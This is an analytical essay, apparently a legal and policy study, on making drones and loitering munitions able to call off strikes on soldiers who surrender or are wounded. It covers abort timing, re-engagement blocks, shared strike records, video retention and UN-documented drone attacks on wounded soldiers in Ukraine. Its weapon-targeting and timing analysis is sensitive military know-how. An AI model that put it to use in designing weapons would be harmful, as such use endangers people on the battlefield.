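The ICRC observes that a person can change from a lawful target into a protected one within seconds. An abort takes seconds too. If the soldier gives up when the munition is d metres away and closing at v metres a second, an operator can save him only if

d/v > image delay + recognition + reaction + command delay + manoeuvre.

The image delay is the time the video takes to reach the operator. Recognition is the time the operator takes to understand that the man is surrendering, and reaction is the time to decide and press the control. The command then has to travel back, and the munition has to turn. If onboard software does the checking, the two transmission delays and the human reaction time are eliminated.

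Simple physics gives an estimate of the time a munition needs to turn aside. If it can accelerate sideways at *a* metres per second squared and has to miss a person by *s* metres, it needs √(2*s*/*a*) seconds. With a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of a falling object, it needs 1.4 seconds to miss by 10 metres. For the same sideways acceleration, a fast munition needs as much time as a slow one but travels much further while turning.

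The other delays below are assumptions chosen to show the pattern, and tests of a real weapon would have to replace them.

| Step | Operator aborts | Onboard software aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Image delay | 0.5 s | none |
| Recognition | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Reaction | 0.5 s | none |
| Command delay | 0.5 s | none |
| Turning 10 metres aside | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Total | 3.9 s | 1.9 s |

Multiplying each total time by the munition's speed gives the distance from the target within which an abort can no longer succeed. The speeds are also round assumptions: 20 metres a second for a small drone, as in the earlier examples, 50 for a faster loitering munition and 300 for a missile. The last two columns assume that the munition's camera shows a man's hands clearly from 150 metres, and give the time between reaching that distance and the last moment an abort could begin.

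| Speed | Last abort by operator | Last abort by software | Time available to operator | Time available to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 78 m | 38 m | 3.6 s | 5.6 s |
| 50 m/s | 195 m | 95 m | none | 1.1 s |
| 300 m/s | 1,170 m | 570 m | none | none |

At 50 metres a second, the munition covers the last 150 metres in three seconds. An operator who relies on its camera could never abort in time, however alert they were, because the munition is too close by the time the picture is good enough. An abort button on such a weapon would let the army say that a human could intervene, but it would not help anyone who surrendered.

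A scout drone that hovers near the soldier and films him throughout can help, as a better camera on the munition does, because the operator does not have to wait for the munition's own picture. A missile fired from 10 kilometres away at 300 metres a second flies for about 33 seconds, and an operator watching the scout's video could still call off the strike if the soldier surrendered during the first 29. The scout has to be in place beforehand, which is realistic for a planned strike on one position but much less so for a weapon searching a large area.

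The operator takes 3.9 seconds when giving one drone undivided attention. If the operator supervises five drones and looks at each screen for two seconds in turn, a man who surrenders at a random moment waits 3.2 seconds on average before the operator looks at the screen showing him. The average total rises to 7.1 seconds, in which time the small drone flies 142 metres.

Suppose that 100 soldiers each surrender at a random moment in the last ten seconds before a small drone would hit them. An undistracted operator has time to save 61 of them, and onboard software has time to save 81. No arrangement saves the 19 who surrender in the last 1.9 seconds. These figures leave out recognition mistakes, and repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If software checks ten times during the approach, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors, it breaks off 9.6% of lawful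 attacks. Requiring the sign of surrender to last another half-second would remove many of those false alarms, but the drone would fly ten metres closer in that time.

### Homing on a target after the link drops

Once an operator has marked a target, terminal guidance lets software steer the munition to it even if jamming or a hill cuts the link to the operator. Without the link, the operator can no longer abort the strike. If the link drops 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 20 metres a second will arrive 15 seconds later. If a soldier surrenders in that time, only the onboard software can call off the strike.

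Tracking software often does very little to protect a soldier who surrenders. A tracker keeps the same object in the centre of the picture, so a good one will stay on the soldier after he drops his rifle and puts up his hands. Sari notes that software which tracks a target until impact keeps its identification of that target current. This is nearly all that the law requires for a tank, because a tank seldom stops being a military objective within seconds. A soldier can surrender or be incapacitated in that time, so the weapon also needs separate software to check whether he may still be attacked, which is harder than following him.

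A future treaty could be worded in a way that doesn't address this problem. Many of these munitions are not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, so the ICRC's proposed rules on supervision and deactivation would not cover them. Articles 41 and 57 apply to these munitions but don't address their design.

Designers could make the munition turn away whenever it loses the operator's signal. Quéguiner's aircrew must do the same when headquarters does not answer. This safeguard would protect people well, but it would defeat the purpose of terminal guidance, and armies that bought the munition to overcome jamming would reject it.

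A time limit on each approval would be easier to accept. The munition could continue for, for example, five seconds after the last picture reached the operator, then break off unless the link returned. At 20 metres a second, this covers the final 100 metres, where a low-flying drone is most likely to lose its signal behind trees and buildings. The limit would prevent the munition from flying a kilometre towards its target with nobody watching. A long-range jammer would still stop the attack, so the army would lose part of the benefit it paid for. Exempting attacks on vehicles from the limit would restore some of that benefit.

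### Munitions that can already turn away

The clearest case of an abort after release comes from a NATO press briefing of 18 April 1999, which Quéguiner recounts. A pilot had launched a weapon at an enemy radar when he noticed a church nearby, so he steered the weapon away and let it explode in woods. Quéguiner cites the incident to show that the duty to cancel an attack can apply even after launch when the weapon is laser-guided. Such a weapon follows a spot of laser light, so moving the spot can move the point of impact.

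The church had been there all along, so the pilot was correcting an oversight, not reacting to a change. But the same control would also have worked if people near the radar had surrendered, because the person guiding the weapon was watching the target and could both check it again and call off the strike.

Militaries can build a way to interrupt an attack into much faster systems. According to the ICRC, defensive weapons such as Phalanx have for years let a supervisor cancel or suspend an attack. Those supervisors protect friendly aircraft and bystanders more than the targets, so their experience is a poor guide to how quickly someone can interpret a human gesture.

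Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can abort without an operator. According to its manufacturer's description, which Sari uses, it flies to a set area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off automatically. This check is easy because the Harpy identifies and follows its target by the same signal. A radar crew can save itself by switching off, even though the radar remains a lawful target. Israel's armed forces and other buyers have accepted that the weapon will abort some lawful attacks for this reason.

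A weapon aimed at people could use the same principle. If its target profile required a man to be holding a rifle, and the software kept checking for the rifle until impact, dropping it would have the same effect as switching off the radar. But a rifle is harder to detect reliably than a radar signal, which is either present or absent, because a bush or a sleeve can hide it. An unconscious man with a rifle slung across his chest would also still match the profile.

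Calling off a strike should end the engagement, and attacking any other target should require new approval. With Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a target to each weapon, which then homes in by itself or under human supervision, according to the manufacturer's account in Sari. The user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target, and the company has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade. In a weapon used against people, such an upgrade could mean that when one person surrenders, the weapon attacks someone nearby whom nobody has checked.

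The American company AeroVironment advertises a wave-off feature for its Switchblade, a small loitering munition, that lets the operator call off an attack. The company's claim establishes only that the control exists. To judge how many surrendering soldiers it could save, a buyer would need to know the shortest distance from the target at which it still works, measured with the delays of a real radio link.

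### Where a diverted munition goes

The woods in the NATO story were apparently empty, but on an infantry battlefield, soldiers hide in woods and civilians may have fled there. A diversion can be safe only if someone has chosen a safe direction beforehand, because the operator will have no time to study a map in the last four seconds. For each approach, planners could mark a field or a stretch of river on one side of the target, and the abort control could send the munition there.

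Steering away is also the slowest way to stop a strike. Detonating the warhead early or disarming it is faster, but each creates a different danger. The distances in the table include the operator's assumed delays but not the turn, and are based on the assumption that an explosion 10 metres away does not hurt the soldier.

| Method | Last point at 20 m/s | Last point at 300 m/s | Remaining danger |
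|---|---|---|---|
| Turn aside | 78 m | 1,170 m | The munition explodes or lands somewhere else |
| Explode early | 60 m | 760 m | Fragments keep moving towards the soldier |
| Disarm the warhead | 50 m | 750 m | The body of the munition still hits him, and the explosive remains |

For a small drone, disarming may be the best last resort, since a person can survive being hit by one but usually can't survive an explosion at arm's length. For a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, disarming makes no difference to the person in its path. A munition that misses can also still kill, as drone wreckage killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

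Calling off a strike to spare a soldier must not harm other people nearby. If the munition can only be diverted toward an occupied farmhouse, it could kill the family inside, and disarming it would be the better choice. But a disarmed munition that lands beside the soldier leaves explosives within reach of someone who has just surrendered, and the troops who come to collect him have to be told where it is.

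### Aborts that fail

A strike can be called off only if the operator has a connection to the weapon, notices the surrender and acts in time, and the abort mechanism then works. In a hypothetical case, the operator has time to save 61 of 100 soldiers who surrender in the last ten seconds before impact. If the connection works in 60% of cases, the operator recognises 70% of surrenders and the mechanism works 95% of the time, about 24 of the 100 would be saved.

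Onboard software needs no link, but its value depends on how well it recognises surrender. The table compares software that recognises 80% of surrenders with software that recognises 30%, assuming that the operator's mistakes and the software's mistakes are independent.

| Who can abort | Saved out of 100, if software recognises 80% | Saved out of 100, if software recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 24 | 24 |
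| Software only | 62 | 23 |
| Either one | 66 | 40 |

A human abort adds little when the software is good, because most of the people the operator could save are already safe, but it nearly doubles the number saved when the software is poor. Armies do not yet know which case applies to them, since nobody has published tests of surrender detection under attack conditions comparable to these. Until they know, it is sensible to let either the software or the operator stop the attack without the other's permission.

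The table applies to soldiers who surrender late in the attack. A second check is less likely to protect a man who was already surrendering when the software wrongly selected him. If the software misclassified his raised arms as a throwing motion at 300 metres, it may well do so again at 100, so the second check needs a person or a different sensor.

An enemy could also try to trigger the abort. A forged command that turned every drone away would help the enemy more than a jammer would, so the weapon has to verify that the command comes from its own side. The ICRC includes tampering and deceptive signals among the things a user must understand before activating an autonomous weapon. However, authentication should not be so strict that one damaged message makes the weapon ignore a real order to stop. The check can be looser than for an order to attack, because wrongly accepting an order to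 stop loses a drone, while wrongly rejecting one may kill a protected person.

### Recalling reusable drones

A drone that drops grenades or fires a gun can call off a strike by not dropping or firing. Unlike a drone that crashes into its target, it does not need to manoeuvre away or find a safe place to crash. It also keeps its ammunition and can go on watching. In 1999, NATO could hold off for more than 20 minutes and send another aircraft to look at the convoy because its weapons were still on aircraft that could wait.

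Unlike a guided munition, a dropped grenade cannot be steered after release. Ignoring air resistance, it falls from a height of h metres in √(2h/9.8) seconds, which is 3.2 seconds from 50 metres and 4.5 seconds from 100. That is about as long as the 3.9 seconds during which an operator can no longer divert the small one-way drone, and longer than the 1.9 seconds for onboard software. Dropping from lower down shortens the fall but exposes the drone to rifle fire.

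Commanders also lose less by calling off a strike when the drone is reusable. A one-way munition may be wasted if its battery is too low for another attempt or for the flight home. An operator who has to explain each lost munition will hesitate to abort, and the munition travels another ten metres in half a second. Armies could reduce the pressure on operators by recording a justified abort as a successful use of the weapon.

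Recall matters most when many people surrender at once. If a whole trench surrenders while a dozen drones are searching above it, a commander needs one order that stops all of them, including those launched by neighbouring units, because aborting twelve engagements one by one would take too long. *Out of the Loop* describes how operators might reprogram a weapon remotely while it searches for targets, and the same channel could carry an order to leave an area alone. Drones that have lost contact would not receive the order, so every drone needs a short limit on how long it may search without contact.

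### Which weapons could meet a requirement to abort

A useful requirement would specify a time rather than a distance or a piece of equipment. It could require that any weapon used against people can be stopped until, for instance, four seconds before impact, and that a person or suitable software keep checking the target until then. Under the assumptions above, existing types of weapon would divide as follows.

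| Weapon | Could it comply against people? |
|---|---|
| Reusable drone that drops or fires munitions | Yes, if the projectile arrives within four seconds of release |
| Slow one-way drone with a working link | Yes, if one operator watches one drone |
| Slow one-way drone without a link | Only with onboard software that can recognise surrender and incapacity |
| Fast missile using its own camera | No, because the picture comes too late |
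| Fast missile with a separate observer and a link | Yes |
| Shell or unguided bomb | Only if it lands within four seconds |
| Landmine | No |

If this rule applied to every weapon, it would outlaw much artillery, and no major army would accept it. Limiting the rule to weapons that select people after launch would exempt artillery shells, since they do not select anyone. The rule should also cover munitions that home on a person after losing contact with their operator. The operator chose that person, but no one is watching as the munition approaches, just as with a weapon that selects its own target. Sparrow's torpedo would fall outside the rule because it attacks a ship.

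The four-second limit is a compromise. A two-second limit would protect more people, but human operators could almost never abort that late, so it would push armies towards onboard software that may not recognise a surrender. A ten-second limit would be easy to meet but would not protect anyone who drops his rifle when he first hears the drone. Proving that the weapon meets the limit matters more than the exact number. Testers could fly the weapon, with an inert warhead, at dummies that raise their arms or collapse at random distances, and record the closest distance at which it still turns away. They should repeat the test at dusk, over a weak radio link, and with an operator who has been on shift for ten hours.

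## Preventing further strikes on people already wounded

After a drone drops a grenade on a soldier, it is often still above him with a working camera and another grenade. He still matches the target profile, but he is now much more likely to be hors de combat because the first grenade has just hit him.

At most stages of an attack, an army has to guess how many of the people in view have surrendered or collapsed. After a hit, it knows the time, the place and roughly what the warhead does to people nearby. Suppose, with invented figures, that a blast catches 100 soldiers at close range, and 30 die, 40 survive but can no longer defend themselves, and 30 can still fight. Then 57% of the survivors are protected. An army should hold fire even if it considers striking a protected person no worse than sparing a lawful target, because its threshold under the earlier formula would then be 50%. Striking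 all 100 again would hit 40 protected people and 30 lawful targets, and use 30 munitions on the dead.

The rule against striking wounded people again is much older than drones. Major R. Scott Adams, in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, cites the Lieber Code, the American Civil War regulations that made it a crime to "intentionally inflict additional wounds on any enemy already wholly disabled".

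### Second strikes, continuing attacks and strikes on rescuers

An attacker may keep firing at someone who is still fighting, even if he is wounded, but it is hard to decide when one attack ends and another begins. At Makiivka in eastern Ukraine in November 2022, Ukrainian soldiers killed a group of captive Russians after one Russian opened fire during the surrender. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022), the debate is mainly about whether the Ukrainians shot everyone at once in the heat of the fighting, or later shot someone who was lying still. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which analyses war footage, regards both the feigned surrender and the killing of the men who had not fired as war crimes.

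Those soldiers used rifles, and the incident may have lasted only seconds. A drone operator who drops one grenade, watches it explode and then drops another can rarely claim that both were part of a single burst. The ICRC counts several strikes on one person as a single attack if they happen at once. Designers could apply this by treating an engagement as over when every munition released has landed. Any later release would be a new engagement and would need its own check. If two one-way drones are 30 seconds apart, the operator of the second has to check the target again after the first explosion and abort if necessary.

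Strikes on rescuers raise a separate legal question because rescuers are usually unhurt. The Geneva Conventions protect military medics, and soldiers trained as auxiliary stretcher-bearers while they are doing that work. An ordinary infantryman who drags a wounded soldier to cover does not gain this status, but the wounded soldier is protected, and a drone strike on one will probably hit both. A weapon that searches for upright, moving soldiers is likely to select the rescuer, so a safeguard that covers only the wounded soldier would leave both in danger.

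### Crawling, reaching for a rifle and waiting for rescue

Military lawyers disagree about even fairly simple cases. In the Lieber Institute's *Hors De Combat* (2024), Major Adam Reitz, who teaches at the US Army's legal school, describes a classroom exercise. A bullet hits an advancing soldier in the thigh, and he drops his weapon, reaches into a first aid kit and screams for a medic. Most students say he may still be attacked, usually because his gun is close by. When Reitz makes the wounded soldier American, most say he is out of the fight. This was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests a useful test for people who approve strikes, which is to show them the same injuries on soldiers in their own army's uniform and see whether their answers change.

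Reitz partly blames the US law of war manual, which protects the wounded only if they are "wholly disabled from fighting". Read literally, that phrase could exclude a man who can still throw a punch. Reitz would replace it with Article 41's wording and presume that clearly wounded soldiers are hors de combat. In his view, a dropped weapon, visible hands and attention fixed on the wound suggest that a soldier is out of the fight, while holding a weapon, hiding a hand or directing other soldiers suggests that he is still in it.

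Crawling alone is weak evidence that a wounded man can fight. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy to get medical care. A man crawling towards his own side is better understood as looking for cover or a medic, and he remains protected if his wounds leave him unable to defend himself. An attacker might say that he is trying to escape, which would end his protection, but escape implies capture, and a drone with no troops nearby has not captured anyone.

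According to Reitz, a wounded person loses protection by reaching for a rifle, but not just because one lies within reach. From above, a hand moving towards a rifle can look much like a hand moving towards a tourniquet. If no friendly troops are nearby, a drone can wait until the person grips the weapon before striking.

When a wounded soldier lies among unhurt comrades, the attacker may strike the others but may not target him unless, for example, he is directing their fire. The same rule applies when only some members of a group surrender. Jasutis and colleagues describe such a group at the Falklands battle of Goose Green, where some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag while others apparently kept fighting. Three British soldiers who came forward to accept the surrender died.

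A wounded man stays protected for as long as he cannot defend himself and does nothing hostile, even if he waits hours for rescue, because Article 41 has no time limit. Umbrello and Wood would extend this protection further. They imagine a train carrying tanks and their crews, stranded behind destroyed bridges, and treat them as hors de combat because they cannot reach the fighting. By that reasoning, a soldier with a broken leg might be protected even if he could still hold a rifle. Few armies would accept this. The practical danger for a helpless man is that the drone that wounded him flies home and another, with no record of what happened, could attack him again.

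### Strikes on wounded soldiers in Ukraine

The strongest evidence comes from the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. In a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, it concluded that both Russia and Ukraine had committed the war crime of killing or wounding injured soldiers. The attackers mainly used exploding drones or explosives dropped from drones. The commission described these cases from footage:

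| Date and place | Attacker | What the footage shows |
|---|---|---|
| Circulated September and October 2023, Luhansk region | Russia | An exploding drone targets three soldiers carrying a wounded man on a stretcher |
| Circulated November 2023, Donetsk region | Russia | Drones drop explosives on six badly wounded soldiers, two of whom appear to wear tourniquets |
| 22 November 2023, Bakhmut district | Russia | Drones repeatedly drop explosives on seven apparently injured soldiers |
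| 24 May 2024, Donetsk region | Ukraine | Explosives fall on four soldiers with life-threatening injuries |
| Circulated 4 December 2024, Donetsk region | Ukraine | Operators let a badly wounded soldier with a tourniquet smoke a last cigarette, then kill him |
| No date given | Ukraine | An explosive falls on a visibly injured soldier on a stretcher |

The commission gives no total for either side, so these cases do not show which army does this more often. It did find that Russian forces followed a policy of killing surrendering or captured soldiers. It had earlier reported that Ukrainian forces shot surrendering or captured Russians in 2022, but knew of no later allegations of that kind. The UN Human Rights Office has verified 129 executions by Russian forces of Ukrainian prisoners and others hors de combat since February 2022, though this figure is not specific to drones. The Independent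 reported in February 2025, without giving details, that UN monitors had also documented Ukrainian forces executing a wounded, incapacitated Russian in 2024.

Drones have also struck civilians who were already wounded. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine describe a couple in their sixties who were gathering hay in the Kharkiv region in October 2024. A drone dropped a munition that severely wounded them, then dropped another as they lay on the ground. Both survived. Another man in the region said he had pretended to be dead so the drone above him would not attack again. Designers should therefore be cautious about treating a motionless person as a deceiver, since playing dead may be a wounded person's only defence.

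The same monitors counted at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances and first responders. On 28 October 2024, a drone killed a paramedic and badly injured two other members of a medical team in Antonivka, in the Kherson region, as they treated people wounded the day before. Ukraine's Airborne Assault Forces allege that Russian crews set traps, according to Kyiv Post's *Civilians, Rescuers Hunted*. After striking a civilian in the Kharkiv region, the crews reportedly left a drone waiting nearby to attack whoever came to help.

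Russian attacks in Ukrainian-controlled territory caused about 89% of the civilian casualties from short-range drones that the monitors verified up to April 2025. *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (UN News, 2025) reports that drones also hit clearly marked ambulances in Russian-occupied territory. The evidence about Ukraine's conduct there is less complete. In its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (October 2025), the commission could not reach a conclusion on Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia.

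*The Lesson, Again* (2026), an opinion piece in CounterPunch, criticises a US strike that left survivors at sea and argues that they should have been rescued and treated as hors de combat. It also cites a former chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who regards the people targeted in such strikes as criminals and therefore civilians. If he is right, the initial attack was already unlawful, and the case has little bearing on how to treat wounded combatants.

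People appear to have piloted the drones in the documented Ukrainian cases, and the crew that waited for a man to finish his cigarette had seen that he was wounded. These strikes are therefore poor evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would make mistakes, but they matter for its design. Asking a person to approve a second strike does not protect the wounded if that person wants to kill them. And if engineers train targeting software on successful strikes without removing such cases, the software may learn to treat a man with a tourniquet as a normal target.

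### What video can and cannot establish

Drone footage can show a wound, a dropped rifle, the time between two explosions and where they happened. For its October 2025 report, the commission examined more than 500 public videos of drone attacks and other crimes and determined the location of 247.

Video from the attacking drone can also clear an army of a false accusation. In 2024 pro-Kremlin media blamed Ukrainians for a video of a soldier shooting a wounded comrade. According to RFE/RL, its journalists obtained footage from the Ukrainian FPV drone that had struck the man first. The two recordings helped them locate the scene near Robotyne, rule out staging and conclude that the soldiers involved were Russian. Meduza (2024) reports that the journalists also spoke to two Ukrainian drone operators who had witnessed the shooting.

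Captions on strike footage are much less reliable than the footage itself. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye*, reports that Russian military channels presented a strike as the "elimination" of enemy forces until independent monitors realised that the target was a young civilian. Cuts can remove the decisive moment. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops' Deaths By Shooting* (2022) notes that one Makiivka video shows soldiers moving on the ground before it breaks off. Even genuine footage may leave important facts unknown. In *Moscow investigates Ukrainian video showing shooting of wounded Russian soldier*, Reuters verified where an Azov Brigade video was filmed, but not when it was filmed or who the wounded man was.

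Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Russian drone footage posted that February and could not determine whether the Ukrainian soldiers in it had surrendered, although an apparently credible voice ordered Russian troops to shoot everyone. Similarly, footage of a man bleeding from the leg may not show whether he can still lift a rifle. Published clips also cannot show how common repeat strikes are, because crews choose what to post. The UN monitors could not review Ukrainian drone footage from occupied territory because nobody had made it public.

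### Blocking a further strike without new approval

Some possible safeguards build on existing proposals or practice. The ICRC wants people to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene, and Reitz proposes applying his presumption to the clearly wounded. Armies already assess strike damage and record many strikes. Four other safeguards are inferences from how repeat strikes happen: a block on re-engaging a person, a minimum waiting time, a strike record shared among drones, and the use of damage assessment to protect the person hit.

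A re-engagement block would prevent the weapon from selecting a person it had already struck until a human looked at that person again and approved a new attack. The human would have to decide whether the person was fighting, not just whether they were alive. The block would stay in place if nobody responded.

After the explosion, the weapon has to recognise the person it has already hit, which may be difficult. A man attacked by a drone in his garden in Mykolaiv told UN monitors that the blast tore off all his clothes. Software that tracks people by their clothing or outline could treat such a survivor as a new target.

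Blocking strikes within an area around the explosion avoids the need to recognise anyone, but the area has to grow if the camera loses sight of a wounded person. Suppose the blocked area starts as a circle with a radius of 10 metres, and a wounded man can crawl at 0.2 metres a second. After five minutes he could have crawled 60 metres, so the circle would need a radius of 70 metres to be sure of covering him. That circle has 49 times the original area. Keeping a camera on him would allow a much smaller one.

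A block stored in one drone does not stop a neighbouring unit's drone from striking the same person, and a one-way munition cannot strike twice. On its own, the measure therefore helps mostly with drones that carry several munitions. Its military disadvantage is that some men who were only stunned will recover and fight again. An army could reduce the disadvantage by limiting the block to people, so that drone crews could still destroy a damaged vehicle after its occupants had left.

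### Assessing damage before striking again

Ordinary damage assessment is used to decide whether a target needs another strike. This works for a radar or a bridge, but when the target is a person, it encourages the attacker to treat survival as a reason to strike again. The assessment needs a separate category for people who are alive but incapacitated or surrendering, and placing someone in that category should end the attack on them.

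A simple rule such as "strike again if he moves" would perform badly. The table divides the 100 soldiers from the earlier example, again with invented figures.

| Condition after the blast | Moving | Lying still |
|---|---|---|
| Able to fight | 20 | 10 |
| Incapacitated | 15 | 25 |
| Dead | 0 | 30 |

Striking everyone who moves would hit 15 protected people and 20 lawful targets. Striking everyone who lies still would hit 25 protected people and only 10 lawful targets. Suppose instead that the drone strikes again only when a man picks up a weapon, and that 12 of the 30 who can fight do so in the drone's view. It would spare the other 18 lawful targets but, if it recognised the action correctly, hit no protected people.

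The assessment could use Reitz's signs as a checklist: whether the man holds a weapon, whether both hands are visible, what he is focused on and whether he is directing others. The camera has to be sharp enough to show his hands. A tourniquet is another useful sign because it shows that he or a comrade has stopped to treat a wound, though someone with a tourniquet on one arm may still be able to shoot with the other.

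A drone that arrives after the first strike has no footage of the explosion or of how the wounded person behaved before it, so its assessment will be less reliable unless the first crew shares its footage. Two operators may also disagree about whether to strike again. The cautious rule is to let either of them stop a second strike, and to require evidence that the person was fighting after the first one. Assessment uses battery power and keeps the drone exposed, and troops under fire may not have time for it.

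### Requiring a minimum wait

A minimum wait before a second strike requires only a timer that starts when the first weapon detonates. Thirty seconds might let dust settle and give a stunned soldier time to show whether he can still fight. The right length depends on the warhead, the ground and the wind, so testers would have to measure how long the sensor's view takes to clear.

As with a hold-fire pause, the wait should be followed by a new check rather than an automatic attack. Attacking automatically after the wait could do more harm than striking at once, because comrades and medics may have reached the wounded person by then. The ambush that Ukraine's airborne forces describe also relies on waiting beside a casualty. An army that required a pause would therefore have to forbid crews from using wounded people as bait, and the weapon would have to treat anyone who came to carry or bandage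 them as a possible rescuer.

Drones operating independently can unintentionally defeat the waiting period. If one arrives 20 seconds after another has struck, its own clock has not started, so it can attack at once. Where friendly troops are close, even a short wait may let a machine-gunner resume firing. An exception for anyone who is visibly shooting, and so has not left the fight, would solve most of that problem.

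### Sharing a record of strikes among drones

Drones would share a record of where and when each strike happened and how many people it might have wounded. Each drone would then withhold force from those people until a human had seen one of them fighting again. The entry should stay active until then, or until someone has collected the wounded, because an automatic expiry after ten minutes would leave a person who lies there for hours unprotected. Collecting the wounded can take a long time. The United Nations' *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation*, which covers December 2025 to May 2026, found that short-range drones prevented civilian evacuations near the front, including in occupied territory.

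Suppose three more drones find a wounded man, and each has a 50% chance of misjudging him and striking. Without a record, his chance of escaping all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the record has a 60% chance of reaching each drone and always prevents a strike when it does, his chance rises to 0.8³, or 51%. If crews also load the latest record before take-off, so that it reaches 90% of drones, his chance becomes 0.95³, or 86%. These figures assume that the drones' errors are independent. Loading the record before take-off needs no radio link in flight, but the loaded copy omits strikes that happen after launch.

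The drone that records a strike must accurately measure its own position and the wounded person's position relative to it. If jamming shifts the position by 50 metres, the record may protect the wrong place and leave the wounded person exposed. Including an image of the surroundings would help, as long as other drones can match it from a different angle. Neighbouring units and different manufacturers would also need a common format, and somebody would have to resolve conflicting entries. Until a conflict is resolved, drones should follow the entry that rules out an attack.

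Drone crews can already coordinate their actions after an initial strike. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine describes Russian attacks in which one drone broke through a roof, another dropped an explosive through the hole and others hovered to stop people from putting out the fire. Forces could also use a record of the wounded to find and kill them. In Russian drone footage that Human Rights Watch examined, a voice reports that a Ukrainian soldier is wounded and orders troops to shoot him. Drones should therefore receive the record as a restriction on firing, and the software should log anyone who opens an entry and then orders a strike at that location.

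The message could be short, so it would need little bandwidth. However, radio transmissions can reveal a drone's position, and a captured drone could reveal where an army has recently attacked. Encrypting the data and giving each drone only a limited map would reduce that risk. The larger drawback is that a wrong entry could shield uninjured soldiers from attack until a person corrected it.

### Keeping the video

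Retained video can reveal that a crew struck a wounded man again and help an army find faults in its software, though it cannot stop a strike under way. The recording should run uncut from before the first strike until after the last, and include what the operator saw, the software's labels and every approval. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell whether the attacker could have known the man was wounded.

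Recording attacks is feasible. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has his units' attacks recorded and analysed to develop strategy, according to AFP's *Art, maths and killing* (2026). At 5 megabits a second, 20 minutes of video takes up 750 megabytes, so 10,000 flights a day would need only 7.5 terabytes of storage. One-way drones destroy any recording they carry, so the video has to reach a ground station before impact. Jamming may cut off the last seconds, which are often the most important.

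When several drones take part in an attack, their clocks must be synchronized. If one clock is 30 seconds slow, investigators may put the explosions in the wrong order or mistakenly conclude that the second operator had seen the first strike. Armies should keep the footage from every drone that filmed the scene, because a crew that chose only one recording could leave out the clearest view of the wound.

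Courts have used video alongside other evidence. A Ukrainian court sentenced the Russian soldier Dmitry Kurashov to life for shooting a prisoner, in a case that also relied on witnesses and experts, according to the BBC's *Russian soldier sentenced to life in jail in unprecedented Ukrainian trial*. IWPR reports that prosecutors in a Ukrainian case over a drone attack on a civilian relied on testimony, munition fragments and messages in which the Russian operator confessed. Russia has also prosecuted drone operators. In June 2026, the Russian state outlet RT reported an announcement by Russia's Investigative Committee that a court had sentenced a Ukrainian operator in his absence to life for killing a civilian in the Bryansk region. None of these convictions concerned a second drone strike on a wounded soldier.

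Armies may resist keeping complete footage because it can reveal their tactics and lead to the prosecution of their crews. If an independent body held sealed copies, embarrassing recordings would be harder to delete, and a delay before release could protect current operations. Recording alone is unlikely to deter crews who already post videos, set to loud music, of themselves killing wounded men. To be deterred, they would have to expect that someone with the power to punish them would watch the uncut footage.

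## Alerting nearby forces and taking people into custody

A drone that holds fire on a surrendering soldier cannot search him, bandage him or take him to a prison camp. He stays where he is, and another drone, a mortar crew or his own comrades may kill him a minute later. His survival depends on how quickly nearby forces learn of his surrender and whether anyone can reach him.

Soldiers have surrendered to machines many times since 1991, but in the cases below people were flying or driving the machines. These cases are good evidence of what has to happen after a weapon holds fire, but they provide little evidence of how well software would manage it.

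### Whether surrender needs someone to accept it

In 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq attacked a truck carrying two insurgents, then radioed that the men had got out and wanted to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that they "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed both. WikiLeaks made the exchange public in 2010 when it published US military logs. Jasutis and colleagues, who recount the case, agree with the scholar Adam Roberts that the advice was "dogmatic and wrong".

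The advice resembles the American manual's condition that accepting a surrender must be feasible. In the manual's example of the anti-aircraft crew, the attacking pilot has no time to react and cannot land to take prisoners. The Apache crew could not take prisoners either, but they had time to report the surrender and wait for a legal opinion. The operator of a hovering drone is often in the same position. If being unable to take prisoners were enough to make accepting a surrender infeasible, nobody could surrender to a drone far from friendly infantry.

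According to Sparrow, the military ethicist Stephen Coleman holds that a soldier can surrender only if a unit is able to accept the surrender and take control of him. Sparrow points out that, if so, designers would not need to make weapons recognise surrender, but the weapons would become unethical in many roles. Sparrow's objection that long searches may amount to denying quarter would also become especially strong. Sparrow thinks that a weapon's inability to take prisoners does not excuse attacking people who surrender to it.

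The rules on prisoners support him. Under a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, a unit that cannot escort surrendering soldiers to a camp must release them unharmed. It must stop attacking them but does not always have to detain them, so an army can hardly claim a right to kill someone because it cannot detain him. Jasutis and colleagues apply the rule to a platoon that holds 60 prisoners in a building 500 metres from its trench. When fighting breaks out, the commander recalls the four guards, who must leave the prisoners unharmed even though they may well rejoin the enemy.

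Practical difficulties can still delay a surrender or prevent the attacker from noticing it. New Zealand's manual allows captors to make surrendering soldiers wait for a lull in the fighting or for more troops to arrive. In 1991, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. A US report argued that soldiers must communicate a surrender when the other side can receive it and act on it, but that argument does not excuse an attacker whose camera clearly shows a man with his hands up.

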